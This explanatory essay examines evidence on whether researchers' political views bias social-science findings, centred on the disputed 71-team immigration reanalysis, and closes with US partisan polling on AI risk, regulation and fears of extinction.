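Each team first reproduced a 2014 study of 17 countries that had found no effect, then extended it as it thought best, using international surveys from 1985 to 2016. The 158 researchers in the reanalysis submitted 1,253 statistical models, and no two teams made the same main decisions or got the same set of numbers.

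To compare the models, the organisers converted each result into an "average marginal effect". This is the change in the probability that a person supports government social programmes when immigrants' share of the population rises by one percentage point. An estimate of −0.02 means that support would fall by two percentage points if the share rose from 10 to 11 percent. Most estimates were close to zero, but a tenth were about −0.07 or lower and a tenth were about 0.05 or higher. At −0.07, a five-point rise in immigrants' share would cut support by 35 points, which is hard to believe, so the extreme estimates are probably artefacts of particular models.

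Borjas and Breznau called a team pro-immigration if more than half its members chose one of the two most relaxed answers. They called it anti-immigration if at least one member chose one of the strict answers, and moderate otherwise. The table draws on their supplementary materials. Results are "strongly" negative or positive if they were statistically significant and in the lowest or highest tenth of all estimates.

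| | Anti-immigration | Moderate | Pro-immigration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teams | 9 | 31 | 31 |
| Models | 134 | 544 | 575 |
| Average estimate | −0.019 | −0.008 | 0.014 |
| Strongly negative results (%) | 11.9 | 8.6 | 2.8 |
| Strongly positive results (%) | 3.7 | 5.0 | 5.9 |
| Average peer rating (standard deviations from the mean) | 0.03 | 0.35 | −0.33 |

The averages fall in the order that political bias would produce, but the gap between the two extreme groups is only 0.033. Borjas and Breznau then weighted the models so that every team counted equally, and adjusted for team size, statistical skill, experience with the topic and academic discipline. They adjusted for discipline because fields teach different methods and may attract people with different politics, so the effects of training could otherwise look like the effects of ideology.

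After these adjustments the gap was 8.5 percentage points of support, with a standard error (how much the estimate would typically vary by chance) of 3.1 points. If politics made no difference, a gap at least this far from zero would turn up less than 1 percent of the time. The data are compatible with a gap of about 2 to 15 points, so even on Borjas and Breznau's own analysis the effect could be small or very large.

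They also ran 883 versions of the analysis and found an effect in 88 percent of them at a lenient significance threshold. According to PsyPost's *158 scientists used the same data but their politics predicted the results*, this convinced Breznau, who had at first doubted the correlation.

### How politics might have entered the analysis

Borjas and Breznau traced most of the gap to five decisions that every team had to make:

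- whether to combine attitudes to different programmes into one score;
- whether to measure immigration as the share of people born abroad or as yearly arrivals minus departures;
- whether to use a multilevel model, which allows for the fact that people surveyed in the same country and year have circumstances in common;
- whether to include every available country;
- whether to include the 2016 survey.

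Combinations of decisions mattered, though no single decision mattered much. The teams used 58 combinations, and Borjas and Breznau averaged all teams' estimates from each one. The combinations pro-immigration teams chose had averages 0.058 higher than those anti-immigration teams chose, about two-thirds of the 0.085 gap. Only anti-immigration teams used the combinations with the lowest averages, and only pro-immigration teams used those with the highest.

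This calculation is partly circular. If only anti-immigration teams used a combination, its average is the average of those teams' results. The combinations would therefore appear to explain much of the gap even if it had arisen by chance.

The experiment also has no record of the models that teams tried and discarded, so nobody knows whether researchers went looking for results they liked. Borjas and Breznau suggest that researchers may just have stopped early, because time is limited and someone who finds a result that fits an appealing story has little reason to keep searching. Borjas and Breznau also point out that the stakes were low, since no team was going to publish its results separately, and they suspect that policy research attracts people who care more about the outcome.

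The peer ratings are separate evidence. Four or five other participants rated a written description of each design without knowing whose it was or what result it had given. Moderate teams received the highest ratings. After adjustment, pro-immigration teams scored 0.65 standard deviations lower than moderate teams and anti-immigration teams 0.44 lower, though the difference for anti-immigration teams could more easily be due to chance.

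Borjas and Breznau conclude that strong views on immigration were associated with worse research. But they concede that the reviewers may simply have preferred conventional designs, similar to the study everyone had just reproduced, and that an unconventional design might be closer to the truth. Reviewers who had all started from the same study could share an error about how to extend it.

### Why the original study found no effect

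The 2022 study concluded that researchers' characteristics did not explain the differences between their results. Its main analysis adjusted for researchers' politics and their design choices at the same time. If politics affects results through design choices, adjusting for those choices hides the effect. A study of whether rain causes car accidents would make the same mistake if it compared only equally wet roads.

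This statistical point is sound, but it doesn't fully explain why the two analyses disagree. When Borjas and Breznau left out the design choices and every other control, the gap in average estimates was about 0.05 (standard error about 0.03) and was not statistically significant. It became significant only when they adjusted for discipline.

### Suppression and the four missing teams

In *Fragile Evidence for an Ideological Bias in the Production of Research Findings*, Auspurg and Brüderl (2026) reproduced Borjas and Breznau's numbers but rejected the conclusion. Part of their case concerns suppression, where two things appear unrelated until the analysis adjusts for something else.

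To see how suppression can happen, suppose 24 teams estimate the effect of immigration, in percentage points, and economists' usual methods give higher estimates than sociologists' do.

| Discipline | Pro-immigration teams | Their average | Anti-immigration teams | Their average | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sociology | 9 | 0 | 3 | −2 | 2 |
| Economics | 3 | 4 | 9 | 2 | 2 |
| Both | 12 | 1 | 12 | 1 | 0 |

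Within both sociology and economics, pro-immigration teams report estimates two points higher. The gap disappears when all 24 teams are combined, because most pro-immigration teams are in the discipline with the lower estimates.

The adjusted figure is right in this example, but adjustment can also create a gap that has nothing to do with politics. *No evidence of ideological bias in immigration research*, a blog post about the dispute, quotes Auspurg and Brüderl's warning that suppression is rare and, without a theoretical reason to expect it, often means the model is wrong. Auspurg and Brüderl complain that Borjas and Breznau never explained why academic discipline should hide an effect of ideology.

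Statistical Horizons' *When do suppressor effects occur* argues that suppression is more common than people might expect, and that a weak raw correlation does not rule out a real effect. Suppression alone is therefore reason to ask for an explanation, but not enough to reject the result.

The treatment of the four teams is a more serious problem. Borjas and Breznau sorted teams into narrow categories by the lead author's discipline and the mix of disciplines among the members, and some categories contained only one team. Because the analysis compared teams only within their own category, a team alone in its category had no influence on the estimated effect of politics. According to Auspurg and Brüderl, this in effect excluded 80 estimates from four teams whose results contradicted the ideology hypothesis.

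How an analysis classifies a single team can change the result substantially. Suppose the invented example has a 25th team of psychologists who oppose immigration but report an estimate of 10. If psychology has its own category, the adjusted gap stays at 2. If the analysis groups psychologists with sociologists, the gap falls to about 0.3. Either choice might be defensible, since psychologists may or may not work like sociologists, but a finding about politics should not depend on that choice.

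When Auspurg and Brüderl changed the categories so that the four teams counted, the effect of ideology was no longer statistically significant. It also lost significance when they kept Borjas and Breznau's categories but used the outcome measure and weights from an earlier paper Breznau co-wrote on the same data. The effect was statistically significant in only three of the 84 models they estimated: Borjas and Breznau's preferred version and two close variants.

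Borjas and Breznau had tried other ways of coding discipline. The gap was 0.068 when they used only the lead author's field and 0.080 when they gave each of 28 combinations of fields its own category, and both were significant. The second check doesn't help much here, because dividing 71 teams among 28 categories probably leaves more teams with no others to compare them with.

Borjas and Breznau found an effect in 88 percent of their models, while Auspurg and Brüderl found one in fewer than 4 percent of theirs. The percentages differ so much because each pair decided which models were reasonable enough to include. If a questionable choice produces a result, hundreds of models that share that choice will repeat the result. Auspurg had made this point in a November 2025 post, writing that "Billions of regressions ≠ robustness" and that unjustified models can drown out justified ones.

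### Borjas and Breznau's reply

In *A Lack of Robustness in Robustness Checking from Auspurg and Brüderl*, Borjas and Breznau (2026) answer that they had already acknowledged their article's main limitations, a small sample and data that other researchers had collected for another purpose. They had, and they had also called their evidence exploratory. But readers still need to know whether four teams can overturn a result from a small sample.

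They also call the claim of a coding error "simply false". "Error" does seem too strong, since their supplementary materials describe the categories openly and fine categories often isolate a few cases. But the criticism holds even if the coding was deliberate, because the effect still loses significance when the four teams count.

Finally, they say that Auspurg and Brüderl have presented no new evidence that warrants correcting their conclusions. The 84 models use no new data, but they show that the result is more fragile than the original robustness checks suggested. That should lower readers' confidence in the finding, even if the published figures need no correction.

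In a version of the reply dated 23 June 2026, Breznau and Borjas point out that Auspurg and Brüderl have published checks of more than ten studies and found every one fragile. They argue that even if social science is often unreliable, such a one-sided record suggests that something other than the studies' robustness is driving the verdicts. But people who check other researchers' work usually choose studies they already suspect, so a long run of failures is not surprising.

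Critics have used the same kind of argument against Borjas. Smith (2026), in *Friends Don't Let Friends Cite George Borjas*, says that Borjas's errors always make immigration look worse than other economists find it to be, and treats the comment as another example. A consistent pattern in someone's past work is a good reason to check their next paper carefully, but it can't settle whether the four teams belong in this analysis. Anyone can examine that directly with the public data.

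### Which answer pro-immigration researchers want

Borjas and Breznau treat "immigration raises support for social programmes" as the answer pro-immigration researchers would welcome. A commenter on the blog post disputed this, saying that their libertarian friends favour immigration partly because it might reduce support for the welfare state, while many left-wing academics would hope for the opposite. The answer a researcher would welcome therefore depends on their views of both welfare and immigration, but Borjas and Breznau's analysis used only views of immigration.

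The objection probably applies to a minority of the participants. More than half were sociologists and over a quarter were political scientists, and American sociologists, at least, are mostly on the left. Misclassifying some libertarians would also tend to make a real effect look smaller, so it is unlikely to explain the gap that Borjas and Breznau found. It would be a better reason to distrust a null result.

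Before the analysis, 55 percent of the researchers thought that immigration somewhat reduces support for social programmes. Pro-immigration and anti-immigration researchers hardly differed in this expectation, and adjusting for it did not change the gap in their results. If researchers' politics did affect their results, it was probably not by changing what they expected to find.

### How much of the finding survives

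The experiment still shows that competent researchers can get very different answers from the same data, and politics need not be the cause. Max Planck Society's *Felix Rusche contributed as an analyst to a large-scale international replication study* (2026) describes a study in *Nature* in which nearly 500 analysts examined the same datasets and often reached different conclusions.

The claim that politics moved the average estimate is now weak. A narrower result uses no controls, so discipline categories cannot have excluded anyone from the comparison. The share of strongly negative results was 12 percentage points lower in pro-immigration teams than in all other teams, with a standard error of 4 points. Perhaps pro-immigration researchers were reluctant to report that immigration damages support for welfare. But Borjas and Breznau looked at several outcomes, and they found no matching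 excess of strongly positive results in this comparison. Auspurg and Brüderl's objections to the outcome measure and the weights might also apply.

The dispute also does not show that researchers' politics had no effect. With a standard error of about 0.03, the analysis could reliably detect only a gap of about 0.09 or more, roughly the size Borjas and Breznau reported. If the true gap were half as large, the analysis would miss it about seven times in ten. The study lacked power partly because the participants were politically uniform, with few anti-immigration teams. Some participants may also have hidden their opposition to immigration because they knew the organisers would see their answers.

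Before the comment appeared, a writer for Heterodox Academy had called the study "further evidence for the importance of viewpoint diversity". Even if the original finding were secure, it would not support that conclusion, because the study sorted teams by how strongly they leaned and never compared politically mixed teams with uniform ones. The teams with the best peer ratings were moderate, but a team can be moderate without its members holding diverse views.

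### A test that could settle the question

A better experiment would recruit as many opponents of immigration as supporters, collect their political views confidentially, and ask about welfare too. Its software would record every model each team tried, as Borjas and Breznau recommend. The organisers would publish their analysis plan in advance, including how they would classify disciplines. Borjas, Breznau, Auspurg and Brüderl could write that plan together, as in the adversarial collaborations that Crawford and colleagues describe.

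Organisers cannot assign people their politics at random, so pro-immigration researchers might prefer certain methods for reasons unrelated to the answers those methods give. Organisers can, however, randomly assign the answer people see. Ferman and Finamor (2025) did this in *There must be an error here!* with candidates for research jobs at a large international organisation. Candidates who made a simple coding mistake saw, at random, either an expected or an unexpected result. Any difference in how often the two groups found the mistake must come from the result they saw.

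A many-analysts study could use the same idea. Half the teams would receive artificial data in which immigration raises support for welfare, and the other half would receive data in which it lowers support by the same amount. If pro-immigration teams merely had different habits, their methods would push the estimate up in one dataset and down in the other, but if they were steering towards the answer they wanted, they would push it the same way in both. The organisers would have to deceive participants until the study ended, and would need many more than nine teams that oppose immigration.

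## Other tests of political bias in published science

The 71-team study covered only data analysis. Political preferences could also affect how reviewers judge a paper, how researchers describe the people they study, whether a finding replicates, and which research the public hears about. Researchers have tested each of these possibilities, but only the tests of reviewers were experiments. The rest relied on correlations or counts.

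### Judging other people's work

In the 1975 experiment by Abramowitz and colleagues, the more liberal psychologists judged a manuscript more publishable when it made left-wing student activists look mentally healthy. The reviewers, who believed they were trying out a standard evaluation form, gave an overall verdict and rated specific aspects of scientific quality. Their politics sometimes affected the verdict but had little effect on most of the specific ratings, with the rating of the paper's statistics an exception. Reviewers may therefore be less biased when they answer narrow questions than when they give a general verdict, though editors usually act on the verdict.

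*Ideological biases in research evaluations* (Finseraas, Midtbøen and Thorbjørnsrud, 2022) describes a similar experiment in Norway, where social scientists also lean left. Finseraas reports in slides for a talk, *Ideologiske skjevheter i (trygde)forskningen*, that 82 percent of Norwegian social scientists support Labour, the Greens or one of two parties further left, compared with 44 percent of voters. Only 17 percent oppose a more liberal immigration policy, compared with 47 percent of the population.

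The Norwegian researchers read about two invented studies, a randomised trial of meetings between ethnic Norwegians and newly arrived refugees and a study of robots in the care of old people. Some read that the meetings had made people's attitudes more liberal, and others that the meetings had made attitudes less liberal. Those who saw the less liberal result rated the study as worse and less important, although its design was identical. Changing the conclusion of the robot study made no difference to its ratings.

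Finseraas interprets this as researchers judging a study's quality by its conclusion, which he considers irrelevant, but a surprising conclusion is not always irrelevant. Someone who has read many studies in which contact reduces prejudice has some reason to suspect a hidden fault in one that finds the opposite. Few people have firm expectations about robots in nursing homes, so the robot study can't separate political preference from ordinary surprise. The older experiment separates them somewhat better because it compared more and less liberal reviewers of the same paper, though their expectations may have differed along with their politics. Under either explanation, an unwelcome result has to meet a higher standard, and in a field whose members share their expectations, that standard will usually favour the same side.

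### Describing conservatives and liberals

Duarte and colleagues predicted that social psychologists would mischaracterise conservatives and liberals. Orly Eitan and colleagues tested a version of this on ten years of abstracts from the field's main American conference. *Datasets from a research project examining the role of politics* (Viganola, Eitan and colleagues, 2018) describes the procedure. The team searched the conference programmes for words such as "liberal" and "republican" and found 846 abstracts. Online raters judged 306 of them politically relevant. Another 2,560 raters assessed these without seeing titles or authors' names. Some rated how much each abstract focused on explaining conservatism and how much it focused on explaining liberalism. Others rated how positively or negatively it portrayed each ideology.

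The abstracts focused more on explaining conservatives than on explaining liberals, and they portrayed conservatives more negatively. The table gives the size of each difference in standard deviations, where psychologists conventionally call 0.2 small and 0.5 medium. It also gives the average prediction of 198 forecasters, nearly all academics, who had not seen the results.

| Difference | Measured | Forecast |
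|---|---|---|
| Conservatives explained more than liberals | 0.21 | 0.41 |
| Conservatives portrayed more negatively than liberals | 0.33 | 0.45 |

The forecasters correctly predicted the direction of both differences, but their estimates were almost twice the actual difference in explanation and over a third too high for portrayal. They moderated their views about political bias after learning the results. In Inbar and Lammers's survey, social psychologists had also overestimated how liberal their colleagues were, so the field's impressions of its own bias are probably exaggerated.

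Liberal and conservative raters saw a slant in the same direction, and the conservatives were, if anything, less likely to see one, so oversensitive conservative raters did not produce the result. The negative portrayals could still be accurate, since the two groups may not have equally flattering traits. Accuracy is a weaker defence of the difference in which group gets explained, because researchers choose whom to explain before they have any results.

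The team also tested whether journals favoured the slanted work. It learned the fate of 137 of the abstracts and found that journals had published 64 of them. Neither kind of slant predicted whether a journal published the research or how prominent the journal was. With so few cases, the team could have missed a modest preference. But the result doesn't support the idea that editors create the slant by choosing among papers, so the slant more likely begins with the researchers.

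### Whether left-leaning findings replicate

If reviewers are easier on results that please the left, more of those results should be false, and other scientists should fail to reproduce them more often. *Is the Political Slant of Psychology Research Related to Scientific Replicability?* (Reinero, Wills et al., 2020) tested this on 194 psychology articles that other teams had already tried to replicate, with more than 1.3 million participants in all. Doctoral students, and then a politically mixed sample of Americans, coded whether each finding had a liberal or conservative slant. The slant did not predict whether the replication succeeded.

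As a precaution, the team registered its analysis plan before working with the data and included rivals who expected different results, according to *Researchers' Politics Don't Undermine Their Scientific Results*, a Scientific American article by members of the team. One member was Jarret Crawford, who had co-written the 2015 article on political diversity with Duarte.

Lee Jussim, another of that article's writers, declined Crawford's invitation to join the study. In *Political Bias in the Social Sciences* (Honeycutt and Jussim, 2023), he and Nathan Honeycutt say the study tested a bad hypothesis badly. They say that scholars of political bias had predicted bias in methods, interpretation and citation, and in which claims a field comes to accept as true, but that none had predicted lower replicability. They also point out that most psychology has no political content. Studies without such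 content cannot test the hypothesis, so the usable sample is much smaller than 194.

They are right about the sample. Suppose 40 of the articles were political, 30 with a liberal slant and 10 with a conservative one, and that 12 of the liberal findings and 6 of the conservative ones replicated. The replication rates would be far apart, at 40 percent and 60 percent, but a gap at least that large would appear by chance about a quarter of the time. PsyPost's *Political slant of psychological research does not appear to affect study replicability* reports that the team acknowledged that its sample was not fully representative of the field and that the labels "liberal" and "conservative" may be too broad.

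Honeycutt and Jussim's complaint about the hypothesis is less fair. In 2015 Jussim, Crawford and their co-authors had described how researchers could fill a literature with false positives by reporting only their best analysis. If researchers do this more often for results they welcome, those results should replicate less often. Honeycutt and Jussim also suggest that the study's publication in a prestigious journal, despite its flaws, may be evidence of political bias, which is hard to reconcile with Crawford's part in the study.

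Still, replication can catch only some kinds of bias, and would miss loaded questions like those on environmental denial. The test by Reinero and colleagues is therefore evidence of whether politics makes psychologists careless with their data, but it shows almost nothing about whether politics affects what they ask or how they describe the answer.

### Economists' politics and their estimates

Economists often estimate the same quantity in separate studies, which makes it possible to compare the results of people with different politics. Economics also has more Republicans than the other social sciences. Jelveh, Kogut and Naidu (2022), in *Political Language in Economics*, chose it partly for that reason. They carried out their comparison in three steps:

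1. They matched members of the American Economic Association to records of political donations and to petitions on subjects such as taxes and government stimulus. This gave them 2,471 economists with a known political leaning and published papers. The two kinds of record agreed almost perfectly. Of 238 economists who appeared in both, none had given to one side and signed for the other.
2. They trained a program to predict those leanings from the phrases in the economists' papers, then used it to score economists who had neither donated nor signed.
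3. They compared the scores with the estimates in 197 papers on questions that matter for policy, such as how a minimum wage affects jobs and whether unions make firms more productive.

Ordinary terms such as "child care" and "minimum wage" suggested an author on the left, while "rent seeking" and "stock return" suggested one on the right. Some of this only reflects differences in the topics that left-leaning and right-leaning economists study, so the program also scored phrases within each topic. "Transaction cost", for example, was associated with right-leaning authors in papers on discrimination at work and with left-leaning authors in papers on macroeconomic policy. Given one left-leaning and one right-leaning economist it had not seen before, the program ranked them correctly about 70 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

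Economists the program placed further right reported estimates more favourable to free markets. Jelveh and colleagues illustrate the size of the difference with the top income tax rate. The "taxable income elasticity" measures how much more income people report when they can keep more of each extra dollar. A standard formula gives the best top tax rate as 1 / (1 + 1.5 × elasticity), so a higher elasticity means a lower best rate.

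| Author's predicted politics | Elasticity | Best top tax rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Furthest left among tax researchers | 0.13 | 84 |
| Average estimate | 0.31 | 68 |
| Furthest right among tax researchers | 0.48 | 58 |

The first and last rows are projections, not results from actual papers. They apply the average relationship across several topics, most of them in labour economics, to the range of politics among tax researchers. Even for an imaginary economist at the far right of the scale, the projected rate is 52 percent. If politics does influence the estimates, the data still seem to limit how much.

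Economists' findings might shape their politics, as when an economist moves right after finding that taxes do a lot of damage. To reduce this problem, Jelveh and colleagues predicted each author's politics again from only the first half of their papers, and still found the correlation. The correlation did not appear for five quantities that they classed as irrelevant to policy, such as the value of recreational areas. This second check is less convincing because the list includes the value of alternative fuels, which many people would call political.

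The most direct evidence is also thin, because only 31 estimates came from authors whose politics were known from donations and petitions rather than from the program. For these estimates, the relationship was similar in size but not statistically significant, although a later passage of the paper calls it significant. Unlike the 71 teams, the economists also chose their own data, so the correlation could arise from what they chose to study as well as from how they analysed it. Jelveh and colleagues tentatively favour the explanation that political preferences, conscious or not, lead to particular findings, but they don't claim to have proved it.

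### Ninety percent left of centre

Manzi (2026), in *The ideological orientation of academic social science research 1960–2024*, measured the politics of publications rather than of researchers. He used a large language model to analyze about 600,000 English-language abstracts from 11 disciplines. Dolan (2026) explains in *New research finds a persistent and growing leftward tilt* that the model first checked whether an abstract was relevant to current political debates, then rated it from 0 (far right) to 10 (far left). Manzi tied the points on the scale to the 2025 positions of well-known American politicians and think tanks.

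Roughly 90 percent of the politically relevant abstracts leaned left. The average abstract was left of centre in every discipline in every year, and every discipline moved further left between 1990 and 2024. Abstracts leaned left more consistently on social and cultural questions than on economic ones. Most of the movement came from new academics entering the fields rather than older ones changing their views.

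The College Fix's *Sociologist looked at 180,000 academic papers over 60 years, 90% lean left* opened by applying the 90 percent figure to social science research in general. But the model classified only 180,311 abstracts, about 30 percent of the total, as politically relevant. Left-leaning political articles therefore made up about 27 percent of all the abstracts.

Manzi checked the model in two main ways before the analysis. He gave it summaries of articles from organisations with known politics, which it placed on the correct side, and papers in theoretical mathematics, in which it found nothing political. Both tests are easy, because a model can tell a conservative think tank from a liberal one and still misplace a careful study of poverty, which may contain no opinion at all. Manzi also reports that the results held up with other datasets and methods, which makes it unlikely that one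 arbitrary choice produced them.

Language models have political leanings. *On the Inevitability of Left-Leaning Political Bias in Aligned Language Models* (2025) cites many studies in which leading models leaned left, and one in which GPT-4 skewed slightly to the left of people when classifying the politics of news sources. It is hard to know which way this would distort the count. The 90 percent figure would be too high if the model placed everything a little too far left, but too low if it mistook left-wing assumptions for neutral ones. Benoit, De Marchi and Laver (2026), in *Using large language models to analyze political texts through natural language understanding*, defend such models as scientific instruments, but found that they diverged from experts where parties avoid stating unpopular positions in their manifestos, as academics may also do in abstracts.

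The fixed American scale creates other problems. It lets Manzi compare 1965 with 2020, but an economist who took the high top tax rates of 1965 for granted may look radical on it without having been radical at the time. Likewise, a British or Australian researcher whose views are moderate at home may sound progressive in America. Dolan also points out that researchers use abstracts partly to attract editors, so an abstract may sound more political than the paper itself.

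None of these problems seems large enough to reduce the 90 percent to 50. But even a perfectly measured lean would not show that the research is wrong. Suppose ten teams study whether lead in drinking water harms children, and all ten correctly find that it does. Their abstracts will probably look left-wing because the results support regulation. If five teams had found no harm, the literature would be politically balanced, but half the findings would be wrong. A study of racial inequality may also count as left-leaning because of its topic, whatever its quality.

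The blog post *What does it mean for social science scholarship to be "ideological"?* suggests a better test, which is whether a paper's conclusions follow from its premises and evidence. Nobody can apply that test to 180,000 papers by reading their abstracts. Manzi's count does show how rarely this literature contains arguments from the right, and therefore how rarely such arguments challenge its left-leaning claims.

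### Which scientists the news covers

Most people learn about research from the news, so slanted coverage could mislead them even if the research were sound. In *The role of political ideology in media coverage of science*, Brown and Gupta (2023) matched about 260,000 scientists to their political donations and used these to give political scores to some 660,000 papers published from 2015 to 2020. They scored news outlets by the politics of the Facebook users who shared their articles, then checked which papers each outlet had mentioned.

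Outlets slightly favoured scientists who shared their politics. An outlet was 2.5 percent more likely to cover a paper when its political match with the paper's authors was one standard deviation closer, so a 1 in 100 chance of coverage would become 1.025 in 100. Liberal outlets favoured left-leaning scientists over moderate ones, while conservative outlets favoured moderates but not conservatives.

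Quality mattered much more than whether the scientists shared an outlet's politics. Outlets of every kind were more likely to cover a good paper by scientists from the other political side than a poor one by scientists from their own. Brown and Gupta measured quality by citations, research funding, patents and the standing of the journal. Other scientists decide most of these, so if a field's politics influences whom its members cite and fund, the measure will be biased in the same way.

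In many large fields, scientists' politics made essentially no difference to coverage. It mattered most in history, the social sciences and earth science, which includes climate research. In earth science the effect was 10 percent, four times the average. This effect reflects the choices of editors and reporters, and doesn't show whether climate scientists' politics affects their measurements. Brown and Gupta also recorded only whether an outlet covered a paper, so coverage that mocked a study counted the same as coverage that praised it.

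### Where the harm lies

Honeycutt and Jussim say scientists' politics need not be a problem if a field has plenty of people with different views, if the topic is not political, or if scientific norms and procedures reliably remove bad claims. They guess that the first condition fails when one side outnumbers the other by about three to one, but stress that this is speculation. Economics is close to that ratio by party registration, while anthropology and sociology are far beyond it.

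The main evidence that researchers' results follow their politics comes from economics and from the disputed study of the 71 teams. But researchers can compare economists' results by political affiliation only because the field has enough Republicans. If anthropologists' politics affected their results just as strongly, almost all the results would shift in the same direction, and comparing one anthropologist with another would reveal very little. The lack of proven distortion in the most politically uniform fields is therefore weak evidence that their findings are unbiased.

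There is better evidence that political bias harms how research is framed. Eitan and colleagues measured this directly, and raters from both political sides saw it. The effect was small, though, and a careful reader can often correct for it by ignoring the adjectives and looking at the data.

Bias in the choice of topic could do more damage, but the evidence for it is the weakest. Finseraas suggests that researchers in Norway have neglected some questions, such as whether men's and women's different preferences help explain their different rates of sick leave and part-time work, and whether researchers put too much faith in public programmes. Politics may not be the reason. We would expect a left-leaning total like Manzi's if researchers or funders had avoided such questions, but also if left-leaning topics interested more people.

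Each type of harm appears mainly in politically charged subfields. Norwegian researchers treated the robot study fairly, and economists' politics did not predict their estimates of a park's value. The problem also varies within the social sciences. According to the same blog post on ideological scholarship, a report by ten academics, commissioned by the administrations of Vanderbilt and Washington universities, found signs of politicised scholarship in most of the fields it surveyed, but the fields differed considerably.

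The set of politically charged subjects can change quickly. Before 2020, scientists' politics had about the same effect on news coverage whether or not they went on to study Covid. Brown and Gupta found that after the pandemic began, this effect grew for those who studied Covid but not for other medical researchers.

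## Party and AI risk views among the public

Public opinion about AI has so far divided only partly along party lines, though AI could become as politically charged as Covid did. In recent polls, Republicans and Democrats are about equally worried about AI in general. Democrats are somewhat more likely to fear that it will destroy humanity, and the parties differ more on regulation and on how fast AI should develop. Polls on one of these subjects are weak evidence about the others, because a parent can worry about chatbots without expecting extinction, and someone who expects extinction may not trust any government to prevent it.

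### General worry

Since 2021 the Pew Research Center, a polling organisation, has asked Americans whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned than excited. Anderson and Bishop (2025), in *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life*, report that 50 percent of Republicans and 51 percent of Democrats were more concerned in June 2025. Republicans had been the more concerned party in earlier rounds, by 59 percent to 46 percent in 2023.

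The parties may have come to agree, or their views may have been moving in opposite directions and happened to match when Pew asked. The national total can't show which happened, because opposite movements largely cancel out. Pew Research Center's *Americans have grown more concerned about AI over time* (2026) reports that 52 percent of all adults were more concerned than excited in 2023, 50 percent in 2025 and 52 percent in June 2026.

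Other surveys from 2025 also found little difference between the parties. *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence* (Eom, Mackey and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 2,519 adults that October. Between 84 and 87 percent of Democrats, Republicans and independents thought AI would be risky for society, including those who chose "somewhat risky", the middle of five answers. Between 47 and 50 percent of each group chose one of the two stronger answers. Age made more difference, since 57 percent of people aged 18 to 25 chose a stronger answer, compared with 44 percent of those over 64. Clearer Thinking studied 16 concerns about AI using data from the same month and found that political alignment had no statistically significant effect on overall concern.

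The parties differ in which harms they expect from AI. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a survey of 1,320 people from June and July 2026. In it, 41 percent of Democrats and 36 percent of Republicans expected AI to affect the country badly over the next ten years, a gap small enough that it could be due to chance. But Democrats were much more likely to expect harm to jobs (66 percent against 50) and to the environment (58 against 37). Environmental protection divided the parties long before AI did, so some of the environmental gap probably comes from older disagreements.

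Questions without a middle answer also make the parties look further apart. In the Annenberg survey, about a third of each party expected good and bad effects in equal measure. When Fox News asked voters in April 2026 whether their opinion of AI was favourable or unfavourable, nearly everyone gave one answer or the other. Fifty-three percent of Republicans had a favourable opinion, and 61 percent of Democrats had an unfavourable one. Many people with mixed feelings seem to side with their party when they have to choose.

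### The probability of catastrophe

Polls on whether AI could end humanity give very different totals, depending mainly on how strong a statement people have to accept.

| What respondents said | Pollster and date | Percent |
|---|---|---|
| They are very or somewhat concerned that AI could potentially threaten human survival | Quinnipiac, September 2026 | 73 |
| There is at least a moderate chance that AI could destroy humanity | Politico, September 2026 | 63 |
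| They are concerned that AI will cause the end of the human race | YouGov, April 2023 | 46 |
| Humanity is likely to go extinct because of AI | The Argument, May–June 2026 | 27 |
| It is almost certain that AI could wipe out humanity | Politico, September 2026 | 17 |

The first figure comes from Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Someone who puts the chance of extinction at one in a hundred could be "somewhat concerned" that AI "could potentially" threaten human survival. But that person would not call extinction likely, and 27 percent did in the poll described in Jain's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026). The polls' dates also differ, so wording may not explain the whole range, but Politico obtained both 63 and 17 percent from a single question.

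Some of the people who told Quinnipiac they were concerned may have been thinking of terrorists or armies rather than a loss of human control. Fifty-two percent of respondents worried more about people using AI to harm humanity, and 33 percent worried more about AI agents acting on their own. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reports a poll with a more direct question about control. In late September, the communications firm Bryson Gillette asked 1,000 registered voters to suppose that companies had built superintelligent AI, and 61 percent thought humans would keep little or no control over it. This result does not measure how likely voters think it is that anyone will build such a system.

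Answers about extinction may also be shallow. When YouGov asked in 2023 about nine possible causes of human extinction, 44 percent of Americans called AI at least somewhat likely to wipe out humanity, but 25 percent said the same of an alien invasion. In the poll Jain describes, only 6 percent of voters named AI as one of their two most important issues. About 2 percent of all voters thought AI was likely to end humanity and named it, while a quarter thought extinction likely but did not name AI. People in that quarter may feel helpless, may expect extinction long after their deaths, or may not have meant their answer very seriously.

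*The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) reports that in Politico's poll, 70 percent of people who voted for Kamala Harris in 2024 and 60 percent of those who voted for Donald Trump saw at least a moderate risk to humanity from AI. Equal shares of the two groups chose the most alarmed answer, "almost certain".

The gap is larger in YouGov's polls, which compare liberals with conservatives. YouGov (2023) asked 20,810 adults how worried they were that AI might wipe out humanity, and 42 percent of liberals and 45 percent of conservatives were concerned. By September 2026, according to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, the figures were 61 and 44 percent. Politico's gap may be smaller partly because Harris's voters included many moderates. But that can't explain why liberals' concern rose by 19 points in three years while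 conservatives' hardly changed.

General worry about AI and fear of extinction are also more common in different groups. In 2023, YouGov found that 63 percent of people who used AI tools somewhat or very often were concerned about AI ending humanity, compared with 37 percent of those who never used them. In Annenberg's 2026 survey, non-users were more pessimistic about AI's effects on the country, with 54 percent expecting mainly bad effects, compared with 29 percent of heavy users. The surveys were three years apart, and AI users became a much broader group in that time. Still, the contrast is a reason not to treat unease about AI in daily life as a mild form of the belief that it could kill everyone.

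### Slowing down, China and trust in government

Most people in both parties want some regulation. In Politico's May *Poll* (2026), only 13 percent of Trump voters wanted the federal government to stay out and let the market decide, although Trump was pushing for deregulation. About three in four wanted strict rules or at least broad principles for companies to follow. The parties differ more over whether the government has done enough. In Annenberg's summer survey, 80 percent of Democrats and 58 percent of Republicans thought it had done too little.

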